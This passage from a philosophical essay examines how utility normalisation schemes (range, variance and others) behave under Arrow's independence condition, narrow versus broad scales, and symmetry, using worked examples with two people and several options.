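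Variance normalisation selects R on the original list, where the ratio of Alice's standard deviation to Bob's is 1.34. Suppose that R is a trip to the coast, and that somebody lists the 9:00 train and the 9:10 train separately, although neither Alice nor Bob cares which they take. With R on the list twice, Alice's standard deviation falls from 5 to 4.90 and Bob's rises from 3.74 to 4.12. The ratio is now 1.19, so P wins. Listing R twice makes R lose because it spreads out Bob's utilities, which variance normalisation then scales down. More copies of R would bring the ratio closer to 1, while more copies of S would raise it towards 1.89.

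Range normalisation uses only the best and worst options, so adding duplicates or lotteries over the existing options doesn't change its result. But adding a single extreme option can rescale the whole utility function.

### Why P and R alone are not enough

We might try to avoid these reversals by leaving out every option that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody. This removes Q, S and T, leaving only P and R. The gap between P and R is then each person's entire range, so range normalisation gives Alice and Bob each a 1 and a 0, and the options tie. The other five scale measures also produce a tie, because normalising utilities over only two options removes everything except which option each person prefers.

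The idea behind this repair is that a choice between P and R should depend only on P and R. Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives makes this precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states a version for utilities, in which the group's ranking of two options must stay the same if everyone's utilities for those two stay the same, even if the utilities of other options change. Range normalisation violates this version too.

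This version looks more generous than Arrow's original, because it lets the group take account of the size of the gap between two utilities as well as their order. In 1970, Sen showed that the extra information is of no use if each person has a separate zero and unit. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule meets the following conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of utility functions.
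- It ranks all the options, without cycles.
- It ranks one option above another if everyone prefers the first.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- It gives the same ranking whichever version of each person's utility function we use.

Then one person is a dictator, meaning that the group prefers whatever that person prefers, regardless of everyone else.

The crucial step, as Blackorby and Bossert point out, is that any increasing transformation has the same effect on two numbers as some positive affine one. If Bob's utilities for P and R are 2 and 10, we can turn them into 0 and 1, 0 and 1,000, or any other two numbers in the same order by choosing a suitable zero and unit. Independence prevents the rule from using his other utilities, which might have shown that the numbers had been stretched, so the rule can use only the fact that he prefers R to P.

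For two people, we can complete the argument with P, Q and R using the Pareto principle from Harsanyi's theorem, which is slightly stronger than Sen's unanimity condition. Harsanyi's principle requires the group to be indifferent between two options that give everyone the same utilities, so one can replace the other. As Blackorby and Bossert explain, this requirement and independence together imply that the group's ranking of any two options depends only on the utilities those options give.

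To compare P with R, we can rescale the utilities so that Alice has 1 for P and 0 for R, and Bob has 0 for P and 1 for R. Rescaling for Q and R gives the same four numbers, so the group must treat both comparisons alike. It can't be indifferent in both, because it would then have to be indifferent between P and Q, and the Pareto principle requires it to prefer P. So either Alice gets her way in both comparisons or Bob does. Every other conflict between them can be rescaled to the same four numbers, so the same person gets their way every time.

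The argument fails if Alice's and Bob's utilities share a unit. Moving from P to R lowers Alice's utility by 10 and raises Bob's by 8, whereas moving from Q to R lowers hers by 10 and raises his by 10. We can no longer rescale one comparison into the other. Adding utilities ranks P above R and ties Q with R, without making anyone a dictator.

A scheme that uses only preferences and has no dictator must therefore give up one of the other conditions. The statistical schemes give up independence, and a different scale measure cannot restore it. Schemes based on two named outcomes or on hours of work also rely on something other than P and R. Dhillon and Mertens quote Arrow as accepting that independence "must be violated" if comparisons between people have to rest on their preferences.

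### Whether other options are really irrelevant

Arrow originally defended independence with an election in which a candidate dies after everyone has voted. He thought it obvious that we should cross the dead candidate's name off every ballot and choose among the survivors using the remaining rankings. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, replies that although the dead candidate may be irrelevant as a candidate, how voters ranked them against the survivors may give some information about how strongly those voters prefer one survivor to another.

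Pearce imagines a sympathetic observer who is unsure what each option would be like for each person and uses their rankings as evidence. She respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone symmetrically. Her choices meet the consistency requirements of expected-utility theory, but by Arrow's theorem they must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pearce concludes that the information this condition excludes is always valuable to her, and that ignoring it would be irrational.

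His argument shows that an observer like this would use other options, but not how. T is evidence that the step from P to R matters less to Alice than we thought only if we have some belief about how large people's full ranges are likely to be. An observer who knew that Alice had unusually strong feelings about everything might not draw that conclusion.

In a passage Pearce quotes, Sen gave a further reason for caution. Rules based on rankings often treat two options as further apart when more options lie between them, but many options may fall within a small interval and none within a large one. Preferences over lotteries avoid part of this problem, since they show where each option lies between two others. Variance normalisation brings some of it back by counting how many options lie at each point, as in the example of the two trains to the coast.

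Pearce's reply also suggests distinguishing the options we can choose from the options we use to set the scale. Suppose Alice and Bob choose R while T is on the list, and then learn that T is impossible. P wins if they recalculate their ranges without T, but R still wins if they keep the old scale, just as Pearce's observer would not replace the winner of an election because a losing candidate had died.

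### One scale per decision, or one for all

Sen calls a normalisation narrow if it recalculates everyone's scale for each decision from the options available, and broad if it uses a single scale for all the decisions that might arise. Ted Lockhart, who proposed range normalisation for people unsure which moral theory is right, intended the narrow form. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for the broad form, partly because every narrow scheme can lead to cycles.

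The paper's example has three options, A, B and C, and a person who divides her credence among three moral theories, here called X, Y and Z.

| | X (credence 0.4) | Y (credence 0.3) | Z (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only two options are available, a narrow scheme gives every theory the same gap between them, so the person follows whichever side has more credence. This has the following results:

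- Between A and B, she chooses B, which X and Z favour, by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between B and C, she chooses C, which X and Y favour, by 0.7 to 0.3.
- Between C and A, she chooses A, which Y and Z favour, by 0.6 to 0.4.

If she started with A and someone offered her one swap at a time, she would trade A for B, B for C, and then C back for A.

Measuring each theory's scale over A, B and C together removes the cycle. Each theory gives the three options the values 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so all six scale measures leave the numbers in the table unchanged. The expected values are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so the person ranks C above B and B above A, whichever pair is on offer. Only the choice between C and A has changed. C is better than A by 2 on theory X and worse by 1 on each of the other two theories, but the narrow scheme treated these differences as equal in size.

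Narrow schemes also cannot represent one decision as more important than another, and the paper gives this objection more weight than the cycle, which it does not regard as decisive. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but narrow range normalisation gives both theories a gap of 1 between the best and worst options in every decision.

In one of Pearce's examples, five kindergarten children face two options. Under the first, four of them may choose 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth dies a terrifying death from an illness. Under the second, the fifth child is treated and recovers. Pearce uses the case to argue that we need to know more than how people rank the options. The case also counts against narrow normalisation. Under it, the extra toy would count as much for each of the four children as life would for the fifth, so the toys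 would win by 4 to 1. On a broad scale that covered both illnesses and small changes in the number of toys, the extra toy would count for almost nothing.

### What a broad scale requires

A broad normalisation has to specify how much each possible decision counts. In the paper's preferred version, the scale measure is the expected range or expected variance over the sets of options the person might face.

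Suppose Alice and Bob always choose among P, Q, R and S, but T is also available with probability q. Alice's expected range is 10(1 − q) + 20q, or 10 + 10q, while Bob's is 10. The ratio of her range to his is 1 + q, so R beats P if q is above a quarter and loses to it if q is below. This ranking of P and R holds in every decision, even when T is not available. If Alice and Bob disagree about how often T will be available, they may therefore disagree about the right choice even when they agree on everything about the options they have.

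The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested normalising over all conceivable options instead. But on many moral views, an option's choice-worthiness depends on what else is available. For example, rescuing one person may be praiseworthy if that is all you can do, but wrong if you could just as easily have rescued two. Such an option has no single value to include in the calculation. We would also still need to decide how to weight each conceivable option.

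If the weights come from the person's current beliefs about which options she will face, they will change as she learns and makes decisions. The relative scale of two moral theories will then change too, even if she has learned nothing about morality. The paper objects that a normalisation should stay the same from one decision to the next if it is supposed to describe how the theories really compare. A changing scale can also lead her to choose an option knowing that she will later wish she had chosen another.

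The paper therefore uses the person's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would start from before taking any evidence into account. These do not change over time. Some philosophers think they are simply a psychological fact about her, while others think that rationality constrains them. Either way, they are hard to find out.

Different people may have different priors, so comparing Alice with Bob requires choosing one prior for both. The paper replies that this is not a new problem, because combining people's preferences already requires shared probabilities. This is true of Harsanyi's theorem, but a broad normalisation also requires a shared probability that each possible decision will arise, including decisions that Alice and Bob will never face.

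A broad scale is also much harder to use. Bob needs at least a rough idea of where P lies among all the options he might ever have had, whereas a narrow scheme only requires him to know where it lies among the options in front of him. The paper accepts this difficulty because its aim is to establish which choices are correct, and it leaves open what rule people should try to follow in practice. But a correct scale is of little help to a committee that has to choose between P and R this afternoon if nobody can calculate it.

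### Duplicates, symmetry and impossible outcomes

To choose a scale, Armstrong sets conditions on how an agent should combine the utility functions it might have. Under his symmetry condition, relabelling the options must make no difference. Under another condition, if every candidate function gives two options the same utility, removing one of them should not change the result. Range normalisation meets both conditions. Variance normalisation and the schemes based on the mean or the mean absolute difference fail the second.

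Assigning weights to the options makes this failure less serious. If R has a weight of a quarter and we divide that weight between the two trains, the ratio of Alice's standard deviation to Bob's stays at 1.34. Giving each train as much weight as P is a different weighting, which someone could defend only by arguing that R deserves twice as much weight as P.

A related condition is that observations that make no difference to any of the candidate functions should not change the functions' relative scale. Suppose an agent will toss a coin and then make a choice worth 0 or 1. If it chooses in advance without regard to the coin, its two plans are worth 0 and 1. If it can plan separately for heads and tails, it has four plans, worth 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The range stays at 1, but the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.35. If the agent can plan around the coin for only some of the decisions that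 the candidate functions disagree about, variance normalisation can therefore change their relative scale. Of the schemes Armstrong compares, only range normalisation meets all his conditions, though he calls it crude.

Armstrong wanted to require full independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it conflicts with symmetry, as the earlier comparison of P, Q and R shows. If the agent thinks Alice's function and Bob's are equally likely to be its own, symmetry makes P tie with R when only those two are available, and likewise Q with R. Independence would require both ties to persist when all three are available, although P is better than Q on Bob's function and equally good on Alice's.

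A critic answered that symmetry is the condition to give up. The critic was fairly confident of this, but endorsed independence only tentatively. The critic argued that some outcomes are easy to bring about and others are impossible, so a relabelling that swaps the two kinds ignores an important difference. The critic also warned that a modeller could favour one moral theory by adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or extremely bad according to a rival theory. T could be such an outcome. To make Bob win under range normalisation, a modeller would only have to add an outcome that is dreadful for Alice and that Bob doesn't mind, even if it could never happen.

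The critic acknowledged the counterargument that, before we know which outcomes are possible, a plan that avoids waste should not let the exchange rate between two functions depend on what turns out to be possible. Suppose a fair coin determines which decision Alice and Bob face. If it lands heads, they choose among P, Q, R and S. If it lands tails, they choose among F (worth 12 to Alice and 0 to Bob), G (worth 0 to Alice and 7 to Bob) and T.

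Narrow range normalisation selects P after heads. After tails it selects G, because T widens Alice's range. Before the toss, this plan has an expected utility of 5 for Alice and 4.5 for Bob. Both would prefer choosing R after heads and F after tails, which would give them 6 and 5. No single scale can select both P and G, because P requires multiplying Bob's original numbers by at most 1.25 relative to Alice's, while G requires at least 1.71.

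These two arguments are compatible. The exchange rate should not change whenever an outcome becomes possible or impossible, and a modeller should not be free to add outcomes to the set that determines it. Weighting possible decisions by probability helps with both, because decisions that cannot arise get a weight of zero and very unlikely ones get almost none. This works for the expected range but not for the range over every outcome with any chance of occurring, because T would then double Alice's range even if its probability were one in a billion.

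To give everyone the same range, Alice and Bob would therefore also have to specify which decisions count and how probable each one is. If they expect T to be available in three decisions out of ten, the ratio of their expected ranges is 1.3 and R wins. At one in ten, the ratio is 1.1 and P wins. They also need to agree in advance whether the scale may change. If they start at three in ten and later learn that T will never be available again, R still wins on a fixed scale. If they update the scale, the ratio falls to 1 and P wins, so Alice would have a reason to delay the decision until T had been ruled out, and Bob would have a reason to hurry.
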